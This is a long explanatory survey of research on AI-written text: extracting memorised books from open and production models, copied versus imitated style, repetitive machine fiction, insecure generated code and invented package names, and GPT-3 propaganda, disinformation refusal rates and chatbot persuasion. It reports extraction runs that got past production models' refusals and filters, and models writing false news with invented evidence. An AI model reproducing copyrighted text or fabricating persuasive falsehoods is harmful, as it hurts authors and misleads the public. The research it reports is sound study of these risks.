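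In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this standard to whole books. They gave the model 50 tokens from a book and multiplied the probabilities it assigned to each of the next 50 to get the chance that it would reproduce them all exactly. Even if each correct token had a probability of 90%, the model would reproduce all 50 only about once in 200 attempts. The team counted a passage as memorised if the chance was at least 0.1%, or once in 1,000 attempts. They repeated the calculation every ten characters through the book. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one memorised 50-token continuation.

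To check whether a threshold of 0.1% was too low, the team tried the method on books published after the models were trained. In one such novel, no passage reached a probability of even one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations. Chance therefore could not plausibly explain matches at the 0.1% threshold.

### What the studies of whole books found

Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a coverage of about 96% for the first *Harry Potter* book and 49% for *The Alchemist*, compared with less than 0.4% for the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*. Starting from the first few words of *Harry Potter*, the team extracted a nearly perfect copy of the whole book from the model.

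Such cases do not show up in averages. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that was part of its training data. An author can learn very little from that figure about whether a model contains their novel.

Commercial models have refusals and filters meant to prevent copying. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025. They counted text as recovered only if it appeared in nearly exact blocks of at least 100 words, in the right order. Their best runs recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so only 4.0% was recovered. These figures don't rank the models, because the settings differed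 between them. Most attempts on other copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

The run on Claude cost about $120, far more than a copy of *Harry Potter*, so it is an unlikely substitute for buying the book. A more realistic problem is that a user asks for a new story and unknowingly receives somebody else's sentences.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced exact text from books by more than 30 other authors, and the longest stretch exceeded 460 words. The models must have learned these passages before fine-tuning. Until it was fine-tuned, GPT-4o had never copied more than 26 words in a row.

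Their headline figure, that models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, is much less reliable. It counts every match of five words or more, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt. Cooper, who also worked on the two extraction studies above, objects that five words is far too short and that the summaries supplied many of the names and phrases the models reproduced. After fine-tuning on synthetic stories, GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, although its longest copied stretch was only 18 words. Cooper wanted the same test run on books published after the models were trained, to show how high a model can score without memorisation.

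The breakdown by Liu and colleagues supports much of this criticism. In the tests across authors, coverage averaged 48.5%, but more than three-quarters of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words. Only 5.6% were in matches of 50 words or more, or under 3% of an average book. The long passages are still evidence of copying, and Cooper accepts this.

It is less clear where the book text in the training data came from. Liu and colleagues searched two huge collections of web text, including the one used to train Olmo 3, for the longest matches. An exact search missed about 90% of those over 150 words, but a search that ignored capitals and punctuation missed only about 13%. The web could therefore have supplied most of them. Training on whole books is still likely, because some matches were missing even from the looser search and 80 of the 81 books are in known pirate collections.

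### Copying a text and learning a style

Copying passages and imitating an author's style both result from training to predict the next token. A model may learn a passage word for word if it appears many times in the data, and its output then matches that particular text. The model also learns habits that recur throughout an author's work, such as short sentences or a narrator who avoids naming feelings, because they help it predict pages it has never seen. It can then write new sentences about new events in that style.

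Some output falls between copying a book's text and imitating its style. When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote about the same knight facing the same pale creatures in the same forest, but mostly in different words. They did not count this as extraction, but the resemblance goes beyond style, and a reader of the novel would recognise the scene immediately.

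Chakrabarty and colleagues compared passages from their fine-tuned models with the originals using ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1. The passages scored between 0.16 and 0.23, which is low for texts that describe the same events, so readers were not choosing copied text.

This does not show that a whole novel produced in the same way would be free of copied text. Liu and colleagues used almost the same training task, and Chakrabarty and Ginsburg worked on both studies. One passage per author is a small sample, and a model that imitates a style in most of its output may still reproduce a memorised page when the plot is similar to what happens on that page.

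### The same story many times

Readers cannot tell from one good machine-written story how similar other machine-written stories will be. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) took 44 story prompts and well-liked human stories of 200–300 words from a Reddit forum where amateurs post fiction. They paired human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so the writers were unlikely to have influenced each other. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, each wrote two stories for every prompt.

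Judges read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative. People judged 100 such sets, and a program judged the rest after matching people's choices 82% of the time. When one of the two candidates came from the same model as the first story, the program usually chose it (80–90% of the time for most models). When the first story and one candidate were both by humans, it chose the human candidate only 30.8% of the time. So a human story's narrative was typically more similar to a model's than to another person's. D K and Hatzel suggest that the leading models write something like the average of what people would write.

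The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because it sets one program against many people. But it fits the position of an editor or bookseller, who receives work from many people using the same few models. Telling the models what to avoid, or raising the temperature, did little to make their stories more varied.

The problem is clearest in characters' names. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models and found that names such as Elara and Elias kept recurring. Without any countermeasure, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had a 7.3% chance of sharing a first name. Banning the most common names mostly made the models overuse others. A system that kept count of the names already used reduced the chance to 0.4%, so a determined seller can remove this clue.

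The likely cause is post-training. Mozo Quesada and colleagues review studies in which training on human preferences made output less varied, apparently because the people rating it favour familiar text. They also cite Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's frequent use of a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

### Books that hide their origin

The romance novelist Coral Hart told *The Guardian* in November 2026 that she had written 370 novels with AI since 2025, under 21 pen names. That is at least one every two days. Hart believes Amazon's algorithm favours authors who publish at least monthly, according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026). She advises other authors not to disclose their use of AI, although Amazon's self-publishing service requires them to report it, according to *Rowohlt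 drops Orélien's novel* (2026), a report by Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing software. The number of titles comes from Hart herself and does not measure readership.

Some authors fail to hide their use of AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a fantasy novel that went on sale with a prompt for an AI to imitate another writer's style still in the text.

Defenders of such books can answer that readers who enjoy a story have received what they paid for, whoever wrote it, and that nobody is expected to believe the events in a novel. Romance readers have long bought ghostwritten books published under invented names, and Hart says she knows authors who employ more than a dozen ghostwriters. The evidence on enjoyment also supports this reply. Besides the preferences in the experiment, 54% preferred the AI passages in a *New York Times* quiz with more than 86,000 readers.

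But people choose a book before they can enjoy it, and the author's name is part of what they choose. A buyer who would have refused a machine-written novel has paid because of a false belief, even if the book turns out to be good. Nobody knows how many buyers would refuse. The readers in the Chakrabarty experiment did not know which texts were machine-written, and the team says it cannot tell whether their preferences would hold if they did. Hart's advice to keep quiet makes most sense if she expects disclosure to reduce sales.

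*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) provides some evidence that people care about a text's origin, though from an unusual group. It reports interviews with expert writers who had just learned that they preferred the machine's text. Many began to place the value of writing in the process and intention behind it, though they may have been protecting their profession. In a memoir, origin matters regardless of survey evidence, because readers take "I" to mean that somebody lived through the events.

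The reply also addresses only the effect on readers. Copying a page can harm the person who wrote it even if readers enjoy the copy. Copyright does not protect a style, but the US Copyright Office has warned that thousands of AI romance novels would probably reduce sales of the human-written ones that the models were trained on. In 2025, an American judge accepted that argument in principle but ruled for Meta in the case before him.

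Hidden machine writing also makes honest authors harder to believe. In July 2026 Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in Texas, lost a two-book deal reportedly worth $2.4 million after questions about whether he had used AI. The blog post *Guilty Until Proven Human* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that his agents said they could no longer substantiate what he had told them. No one has established that a machine wrote the book. Falade says that the story and the voice are his own, and that he has time-stamped drafts, notes and messages to support this.

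## Code: programs that look right and are wrong

A computer can check a machine-written program by running it and comparing the result with the right answer, which it cannot do with a news story or a novel.

### From GPT-3 to Codex

GPT-3's training mix had no separate source of program code, but GPT-3 gained a slight ability to program from the code on ordinary web pages, such as tutorials and forum answers. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that it could write simple Python programs from English descriptions, although nobody had trained it specifically to do so.

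OpenAI then built Codex by training GPT-3 models further on code. In May 2020 the team collected Python files from 54 million public repositories (project folders) on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. It removed files that looked auto-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, which left 159 gigabytes. None of these filters checked whether a program worked or was secure. Starting from GPT-3 made training faster but did not improve the final result, although the team had expected GPT-3's knowledge of language to help. Codex's programming skill therefore came almost entirely from the repositories.

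To measure that skill, the team wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems. Each one gives the first line of a function (a self-contained piece of a program) and a description of what it should do, such as adding up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. The model writes the rest, and a computer runs the finished function on an average of 7.7 tests per problem. The function must pass them all. The problems had to be new because GitHub already contains solutions to many published ones.

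The score is called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If a model writes n programs for a problem and c of them pass, then:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k programs out of n, so the fraction is the chance of picking only failures. If 3 out of 10 programs pass, pass@1 is 30% and pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%. The final score is the average over all problems.

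With one attempt per problem, the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems, and a GPT-3 model of the same size solved none. GPT-J, an open model half that size, solved 11.4%. About 8% of GPT-J's training data was code from GitHub, so even a modest share of code made a large difference. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2%.

Making many attempts helps much less without tests to identify a correct one. A version of Codex with extra training on correct functions solved 77.5% of the problems when tests were used to choose among 100 attempts, but only 44.5% when the attempt with the highest average token probability was chosen instead.

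These scores are now out of date, and in late 2026 coding models work on whole codebases. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports results from the company's own benchmark of ten tasks from private business software. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5.1, had a success rate of 38.8%.

### Errors that show and errors that do not

Codex can write code that looks right but is wrong. In one example, it was told to take four numbers, x, y, z and w, add 3 to y, subtract 4 from both x and w, and return the product of all four. It wrote four tidy lines that added 3 to y and subtracted 4 from x, but returned z times w without using either result. Someone skimming the program could easily miss the error, but a single test exposes it. With x = 5, y = 1, z = 2 and w = 6, the program returns 12 instead of 1 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 16.

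Many mistakes in a program stop it from running or produce an obviously wrong result, so the programmer finds them within minutes. News articles can't be tested this way. For example, reading GPT-3's article about the United Methodist Church doesn't reveal its mistake about the church's history.

But testers only find problems in the cases they think to test. A program with a security flaw works as its author intended in normal use, but not when an attacker gives it unusual input. A programmer testing a new login page types in a name and password, sees that it works, and moves on. This kind of error is more like the false sentence about the Methodists, because it can go unnoticed until someone with the right knowledge looks for it.

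### Flaws learned from public code

In June 2021 GitHub released Copilot, a Codex-based assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, tested how often its suggestions were insecure. They wrote 89 scenarios, each an unfinished program that someone could easily complete in a way that works but has a particular flaw. Most of the flaws came from a list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses by the research organisation MITRE.

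Copilot offered up to 25 suggestions per scenario, which gave 1,689 usable programs. A scanning tool checked the programs for the flaw in question, and the researchers checked by hand where the tool could not. About 40% of the programs had the flaw, and the rate was similar (39%) among Copilot's top suggestions.

| Part of the test | Scenarios | Programs | Share with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 common weaknesses, in C and Python | 54 | 1,084 | 44% |
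| Variations on one database task, in Python | 17 | 407 | 37% |
| Hardware designs, in Verilog | 18 | 198 | 28% |

The researchers chose situations that invite mistakes, so the 40% figure does not apply to everything Copilot wrote in 2021. On the other hand, they counted only the flaw each scenario was about. They did not give the same scenarios to human programmers, so the result cannot show whether Copilot was worse than the people whose code it had learned from.

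Password storage shows how such flaws arise. A website should keep passwords only in scrambled form. Programmers once considered a scrambling method called MD5 good enough for this. It no longer is, but old programs that use it are still on GitHub. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 out of 100 public programs use MD5 to scramble passwords. A model lowers its loss by giving MD5 a probability of about 70% at that step, and the loss does not measure security. When Pearce and colleagues asked Copilot for a page where new users register, 18 of its 20 programs protected the password badly, and MD5 was a frequent choice. When the unfinished program already loaded bcrypt, a modern tool for scrambling passwords, only 5 of 21 programs protected the password badly.

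Pearce and colleagues called this explanation a theory because nobody had measured how common each flaw was across GitHub. Their experiment with a database task gives more direct evidence that Copilot continued whatever pattern it was given. The task was to remove an email address from a mailing list. In the flawed version, the program pastes the address straight into a database command, so a visitor can type text that the database will run as a command.

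| Change to the unfinished program | Flawed suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| A secure database function added above | 0 of 18 |
| A flawed database function added above | 17 of 18 |
| The words "in a secure manner" added to the instruction | 10 of 25 |

The example functions worked like the news articles in GPT-3's few-shot prompt. Asking for security made no clear difference, since the rise from 6 to 10 could easily be chance. OpenAI had seen something similar with Codex, which wrote worse code than it could when the prompt contained subtle bugs, even if the prompt also asked for correct code. This gap was wider in larger models.

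A programmer working on an old, insecure project will therefore tend to get more insecure code, even if no one planted bad examples in the training data.

### Do newer models write safer code?

On a fixed set of tasks, they do. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) followed seven families of models through three generations each. Each of the 32 models wrote 100 programs for each of 119 tasks, 380,800 in all, in five programming languages. The researchers tested every program with ordinary input to see if it worked and with hostile input to see if it was secure. The prompts did not mention security, and most programmers' requests probably don't either.

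The most worrying programs pass the ordinary test but fail the hostile one. For OpenAI's main models, the share of such programs fell from 30% with GPT-4o in 2024 to 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, but all of that improvement came with GPT-5 in 2025. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the share was 28%, hardly better than for Gemini 1.5 Pro two years earlier.

Google's figure understates its progress, though, because a program that doesn't work can't count as working but insecure, and only 69% of the older model's programs worked, compared with 94% of the newer one's. Among working programs, the insecure share fell from about 44% to 30%. All seven families improved over the three generations by at least one of the study's measures, but none came close to eliminating insecure programs. The tasks are older than most of the models, so some may have been in the training data, which would make the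 improvement look larger than it is.

The study did not include Claude, but an earlier one by Cannavale and colleagues used the same tasks and found that the gap had also narrowed for Claude Sonnet.

The share of flawed programs depends heavily on the tasks and on what counts as a flaw, so comparing the 13% with Copilot's 40% doesn't show that the problem has shrunk by two-thirds. In *Broken by Default* (2026), seven models answered 500 prompts each, and between 48% and 62% of each model's programs were vulnerable. GPT-4o, the model with the 30% result above, did worst. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) offers a closer comparison with the original Copilot test. It replicated that test and found flaws in about 27% of programs, according to a summary in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026).

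*SecureForge* (2026) reports that more than 13% of leading models' programs had vulnerabilities even when the prompt asked for secure code and included a scanning tool's guidelines.

Some flaws persist in newer models. Nearly every model that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested wrote code that logs users' messages without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries. The fix is a single step, so lack of ability is unlikely to be the cause. One plausible reason is that developers train models to pass tests, and training doesn't penalize a flaw that no test covers. Newer models have also introduced flaws that older ones avoided. For example, several of the latest models handled a simple text search with a more powerful method than necessary, one that an attacker can use to tie up the computer.

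The surrounding code matters as much as it did in 2021. In a task that involved reading data in a format called YAML, 80% of the working Python programs were insecure when the prompt loaded an unsafe reader, while none were in JavaScript, where the reader is safe by default. Developers of such tools can therefore remove some flaws by making the safe option the default, without waiting for better models.

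Flawed suggestions also end up in real software. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) examined code that programmers had accepted from Copilot and published. Programmers may be less careful with such code. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more confident that it was secure.

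### Packages that do not exist

Programmers usually rely on packages, ready-made pieces of code that they install from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist.

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. Half of the prompts came from questions on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. Few answers contained an explicit install command, so the team mostly asked each model which packages the code needed. It then checked the names against lists of every package in the two registries.

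Of the 2.23 million package names the models generated, 19.7% referred to packages that did not exist, with 205,474 different names among them. The average rate was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. Most of the open models were small, and the team ran them in compressed form to match what an ordinary user's computer can handle.

Most of these names were not simple misspellings, and nearly half differed from every real package name by at least six letters. Only 0.17% were names of deleted packages. About 9% of the invented Python names existed in JavaScript's registry. Package names follow loose conventions, so a model can invent one that looks normal, much as it can make up a plausible name for a local official.

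To see whether the errors were random, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. So some invented names result from random sampling, while others are the model's most likely answer. More cautious rules for choosing tokens did not help, because they favour the most likely token even when it is wrong.

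When a model invents a package name, the mistake is normally harmless, because the installation fails and the programmer sees an error message. But anyone can publish a package under an unused name in an open registry. If someone has published malicious software under the invented name, the installation succeeds and testing no longer catches the mistake. This will probably never matter for a name that comes up once by chance, but a name that a model gives repeatedly could mislead many people. Checking that the package exists doesn't protect the programmer, because it doesn't show who made the package.

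Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% did not exist, about the same as for commercial models two years earlier. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, was no worse than the others. Smaller open models still do badly. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that about a quarter of the Python package names from eight models were invented, including nearly half of those from one small Qwen model.

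Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of invented package names appeared in only one model's output. Churilov found 104 invented names that all five models produced. A likely reason is that the companies train on much the same web pages, including tutorials that call a package by an informal name instead of its real one. Better post-training at one company would not remove such a name from the others' models.

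People occasionally register these names. Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's data, 25 had become real packages about six months later. At least one contained malware and at least one was an empty placeholder, but Churilov did not inspect the contents of most. Only one of the 104 shared names was registered, even though Churilov's list of them had been accidentally public for most of that time. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

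## A survey experiment with propaganda written by GPT-3

A made-up package name usually causes an error message, but readers may believe a false claim in an article. Kreps and colleagues found that GPT-2 stories changed few opinions, but those stories were not meant to persuade. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 write articles that argue for a position and compared them with real propaganda.

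### Matching GPT-3's articles to real propaganda

The team started with six English-language articles, 151 to 308 words long, that journalists or researchers had traced to covert and probably state-aligned campaigns from Iran or Russia. It summed up the main point of each in one sentence, the thesis. In short, the six theses were:

- US drone strikes in the Middle East mostly target civilians.
- Sanctions on Iran and Russia help the US control businesses and governments in Europe.
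- The US faked reports of a Syrian chemical attack to justify striking an air base.
- Western sanctions have caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria.
- The US attacked Syria to gain control of an oil-rich region.
- Saudi Arabia promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border.

Several of these claims are false or debatable. GPT-3 wrote three articles on each topic, 18 in all. Its few-shot prompt contained three propaganda articles on unrelated topics, which set the style, and one or two sentences from the original article, which supplied the claim. The team discarded articles that were much shorter or longer than the real propaganda but did no other selection.

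The GPT-3 articles were unpolished. Stafford's newsletter review, which shares the paper's title, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, reprints one of the drone articles. The article cites a report that counted 966 civilian deaths in Pakistan between 2004 and 2016, then gives contradictory death tolls of more than ten people a day, seven a month and four a week.

In December 2021 a survey company recruited adults who roughly matched the US population. After the team excluded people who failed attention checks or rushed, 8,221 remained. Each respondent first rated four of the theses without reading anything about them. They then read one article on each of the other two topics, either an original or one of GPT-3's, and rated those two theses. The main measure is the share who agreed or strongly agreed on a five-point scale. Afterwards the team told respondents that the articles came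 from propaganda sources and might be false.

| What respondents read | Agreed with the thesis | Rise over no article |
|---|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% | – |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 points |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% | 19.1 points |
| GPT-3, without articles that missed the point | 45.6% | 21.2 points |
| GPT-3, edited prompts | 46.4% | 22.0 points |
| GPT-3, edited prompts, best of three | 52.7% | 28.3 points |

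With no human help beyond the prompt, GPT-3 achieved 83% of the original propaganda's effect. Two of its 18 articles never made the intended claim. Without them, the gap between GPT-3 and the original propaganda was 1.8 points and no longer statistically significant. The averages imply that these two articles scored about 19 points lower than the others on their topics, so they had hardly any effect on readers.

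The edited prompts simulated a propagandist who writes good English. The real articles contained typos and grammatical errors, so the team corrected the three examples and gave GPT-3 the plain thesis instead of an excerpt. These edits also brought agreement to about the level produced by the real articles. The effects were similar across political parties, demographic groups and levels of news consumption.

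The test may have favoured GPT-3. The researchers decided what each original article was trying to say, put that point in GPT-3's prompt, and asked readers about the same point. An original article that mainly argued for something else would have looked weaker than it was. To check for this, the team also asked readers whether the articles were trustworthy and well written, and GPT-3's did at least as well as the originals. This was an easy standard to meet, since only 38.7% of readers found the originals trustworthy.

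### Why the best-of-three figure is too high

For each topic, the team chose the article with the highest agreement score, then reported the average of those scores. The result, 52.7%, seems to show GPT-3 beating human propagandists, but Stafford points out that discarding the lowest-scoring articles has to raise the average.

Some of the rise must be luck. If all the articles had the same number of readers, each had about 390, and its agreement score had a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. If three articles were equally persuasive, the highest of their scores would still be about 0.85 standard errors, or 2 points, too high on average. That is less than the 6.3 points gained by choosing the best articles, so some articles probably were more persuasive than others.

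The comparison is also unfair because only one version of each original was tested. Human propagandists who wrote three versions of every article and kept the best would have scored higher too. A fairer test would use one group of readers to choose the best articles and another to measure their effect. Propagandists could choose the best drafts by trying them out on paid readers, so the strategy is realistic even though the figure is inflated.

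### Did readers believe what they agreed with?

Respondents gave their ratings straight after reading. Stafford expects that anyone who repeated the study would get the same result, but doubts that the result shows persuasion. Someone with no strong view may agree that most drone strikes hit civilians because they have just read it. They might not bet money on the claim or remember it a week later. Chen and colleagues, in their chatbot experiment on tuition fees, asked people again after five weeks, but Goldstein and colleagues did not.

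If respondents mostly repeated what they had read, any article that clearly stated the claim would score about the same, and the test could not distinguish good propaganda from bad. This would weaken the comparison even though people who read the originals had the same reasons to agree. The two articles that left the claim out had almost no effect, which would be expected whether respondents were repeating claims or had been persuaded by the articles.

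The effect may also depend on the topic. Goldstein said in Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine* (2024) that people may know little about foreign policy and not have made up their minds, while AI propaganda might have less effect on which candidate voters prefer. His co-author Michael Tomz replied that small effects can still matter because many elections are close.

The survey showed every respondent an article. If only one person in a hundred in a real campaign's audience read an article by GPT-3, a 19.1-point rise among readers would be a rise of about 0.2 points across the whole audience.

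Goldstein and colleagues give two reasons their estimates may be too low. Models have improved since GPT-3, and propagandists can make the same point in many articles instead of one. If the articles differ in wording, they may look like the views of many independent people and be harder to trace to one source. The money saved on writing could pay for fake accounts and news websites.

Models have improved since GPT-3, but its articles were already almost as persuasive as the human ones, so a better model would have to be far more persuasive than the human writers to make much difference. The argument about volume is stronger in principle, but the experiment did not test it. Researchers have since tested conversations with newer models. They have also repeated the measurement on articles from a real Russian-backed site, where AI increased output without making the articles less persuasive,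 according to PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*.

The experiment's most useful result is therefore how little human labour GPT-3 needed to produce usable propaganda by 2021. Someone could give it a few sample articles and a sentence stating the claim, and then only had to discard the occasional article that missed the point.

### True and false tweets

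Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, tested whether people fall for machine-written falsehoods by asking them directly which tweets were true. They used 220 tweets on 11 topics, including climate change, vaccines and autism, and the flat Earth. For each topic, GPT-3 wrote five true and five false tweets, and real Twitter users wrote five of each. The team recruited 697 people through Facebook advertisements in late 2022. Each person saw one tweet per topic and judged whether it was accurate and whether a person or an AI had written it.

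| Kind of tweet | Judged correctly as true or false |
|---|---|
| True, by a Twitter user | 72% |
| True, by GPT-3 | 84% |
| False, by a Twitter user | 92% |
| False, by GPT-3 | 89% |

GPT-3's false tweets fooled people 11% of the time, and the human ones 8%. The difference is statistically significant but small, much smaller than GPT-3's advantage with true tweets. People also judged GPT-3's true tweets faster, taking 21 seconds on average instead of 29 for the human ones. The team thinks GPT-3's writing is easier to understand. But the human tweets were a random sample of what people post, while GPT-3 had instructions to explain, for instance, why climate change is real. A health agency's tweets would have been a tougher comparison.

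People could not tell whether a human or GPT-3 had written the tweets. They answered "human" about 63% of the time for both, much as the readers of GPT-3's stories and recipes had done. Their confidence that they could spot AI text fell by about a point on a five-point scale during the test, before they saw their scores, while their confidence that they could spot false information rose.

These figures do not measure persuasion. Most adults have already heard that vaccines do not cause autism, and people who know they are taking a quiz about disinformation are on their guard. The results are therefore consistent with those of Goldstein and colleagues, whose respondents had probably never thought about who controls Syria's oil.

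GPT-3 complied with 80 of 102 requests for false tweets and 99 of 101 requests for true ones. It was less likely to comply on some topics, such as vaccines and autism. Spitale and colleagues assume that the training data contained more text debunking the claim that vaccines cause autism than text debunking other false claims.

### Ten models and twenty false stories

In *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2023) had a wider range of models write whole news articles. They took 20 false or misleading stories from fact-checkers, for example that actors had posed as COVID-19 patients or that the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha was staged, and asked ten models for articles supporting each one. Half of the prompts gave only a headline, and half added a paragraph of background. Each model wrote three articles per prompt, for a total of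 1,200. They estimated that generating all of them with ChatGPT would have cost about $10, or less than a cent each.

Two researchers rated each of the 840 articles from seven of the models on whether it looked like news, supported the story and added plausible arguments. Most models supported most of the stories and made up names, events and statistics as evidence. The largest GPT-3 model and Vicuna, an open model, were the most dangerous by these measures. Among three sizes of GPT-3, larger models wrote more convincing news and supported the false stories more strongly. But the largest was also a later version trained on newer data, so size may not be the only reason.

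The models' articles supported notorious health hoaxes less than local stories, such as a claim that Nigerians could print their own voting cards. Vykopal and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data contains less text about local claims, including text that contradicts them. Spitale and colleagues gave the same explanation for GPT-3's tweets, but neither team searched the training data to confirm it. If they are right, language models would help propagandists most with new or local falsehoods, which fact-checkers are also least likely to have covered. Propagandists can also supply information missing from the training data, since adding the paragraph of background made the articles support the false story more closely.

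Only two of the seven models showed any safety behaviour. Falcon, an open model from the United Arab Emirates, refused 35 of its 120 requests and added a disclaimer to 11 articles. ChatGPT refused three requests and added 12 disclaimers, which a propagandist could easily delete. GPT-4 judged the output of the three newest models and found 42 refusals by Meta's Llama 2, one by GPT-4 and none by Mistral. These counts are rough, because GPT-4 had found only 17 of the 35 refusals that people identified in Falcon's output.

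The study shows what the models of 2023 would write on request, which developers can change through post-training. It did not measure whether readers found the articles convincing.

### Do newer models refuse to write false news?

Models released in 2024 differed just as widely. Zugecova, Macko and colleagues (2024) used six of the same 20 stories in *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation*. Google's Gemma 2 refused about 65% of requests, Llama 3.1 about 5% and GPT-4o at most 1%. Models refused less often when asked to aim an article at a particular group, such as parents or pensioners, although such a request should be a warning sign.

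Models have difficulty refusing the right requests because parts of a disinformation campaign look harmless on their own. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 2,200 prompts, covering news articles about invented scandals and changed voting dates as well as profiles for fake accounts. A request to write a short biography for a left-wing Twitter user in a British town could come from a novelist. Only three of the 13 models refused more than 10% of requests in either part of the test. Two of those three, Llama 2 and an early Gemma, also refused some ordinary questions about elections.

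By 2026 some developers had made much more progress than others. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a regularly updated test of requests for material for influence operations, found these compliance rates in July:

| Models | Requests they complied with |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | 9–13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Luna and Terra | 45–54% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash | 62–67% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash Lite | 64–66% |

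The capable models at the bottom of the table show that refusal does not simply improve with writing ability. Developers have to train models to refuse, and an operator who gets a refusal from Claude can try another model.

Anthropic reported even better results for its Claude models in its own test of 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. The test checks compliance with Anthropic's election policy, so it covers a narrower range of misuse.

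Claude almost never refused in a different setting. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) asked ten models to write posts supporting 540 false claims in a simulated social network. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 times, Opus 5 refused three times, and the other eight models, including GPT-5.5, never refused. This is probably because a newly invented claim looks less like propaganda than a political message does. Training a model to refuse political propaganda may therefore do little to stop it from writing other kinds of false news.

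## Newer models in conversation: do false claims persuade as well as true ones?

GPT-3's propaganda articles were the same for every reader, but a chatbot can respond to each person's doubts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that a conversation with GPT-4o changed people's opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%.

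These conversations were about political opinions, which are rarely simply true or false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether true claims persuade better than false ones by having models argue both for and against conspiracy theories.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The team ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people whose rating was between 25 and 75 could continue, so everyone's belief had room to rise or fall. A fact-checking program later rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

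A chatbot then tried to convince half of the participants that their theory was true and the other half that it was false. In three of the experiments, the chatbot was instructed to build the strongest case it could and allowed to invent evidence, whichever side it argued. Participants typically sent four or five messages over five to ten minutes. They knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form had warned them that the information might be wrong.

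| Model | Belief after arguments for the theory | Belief after arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
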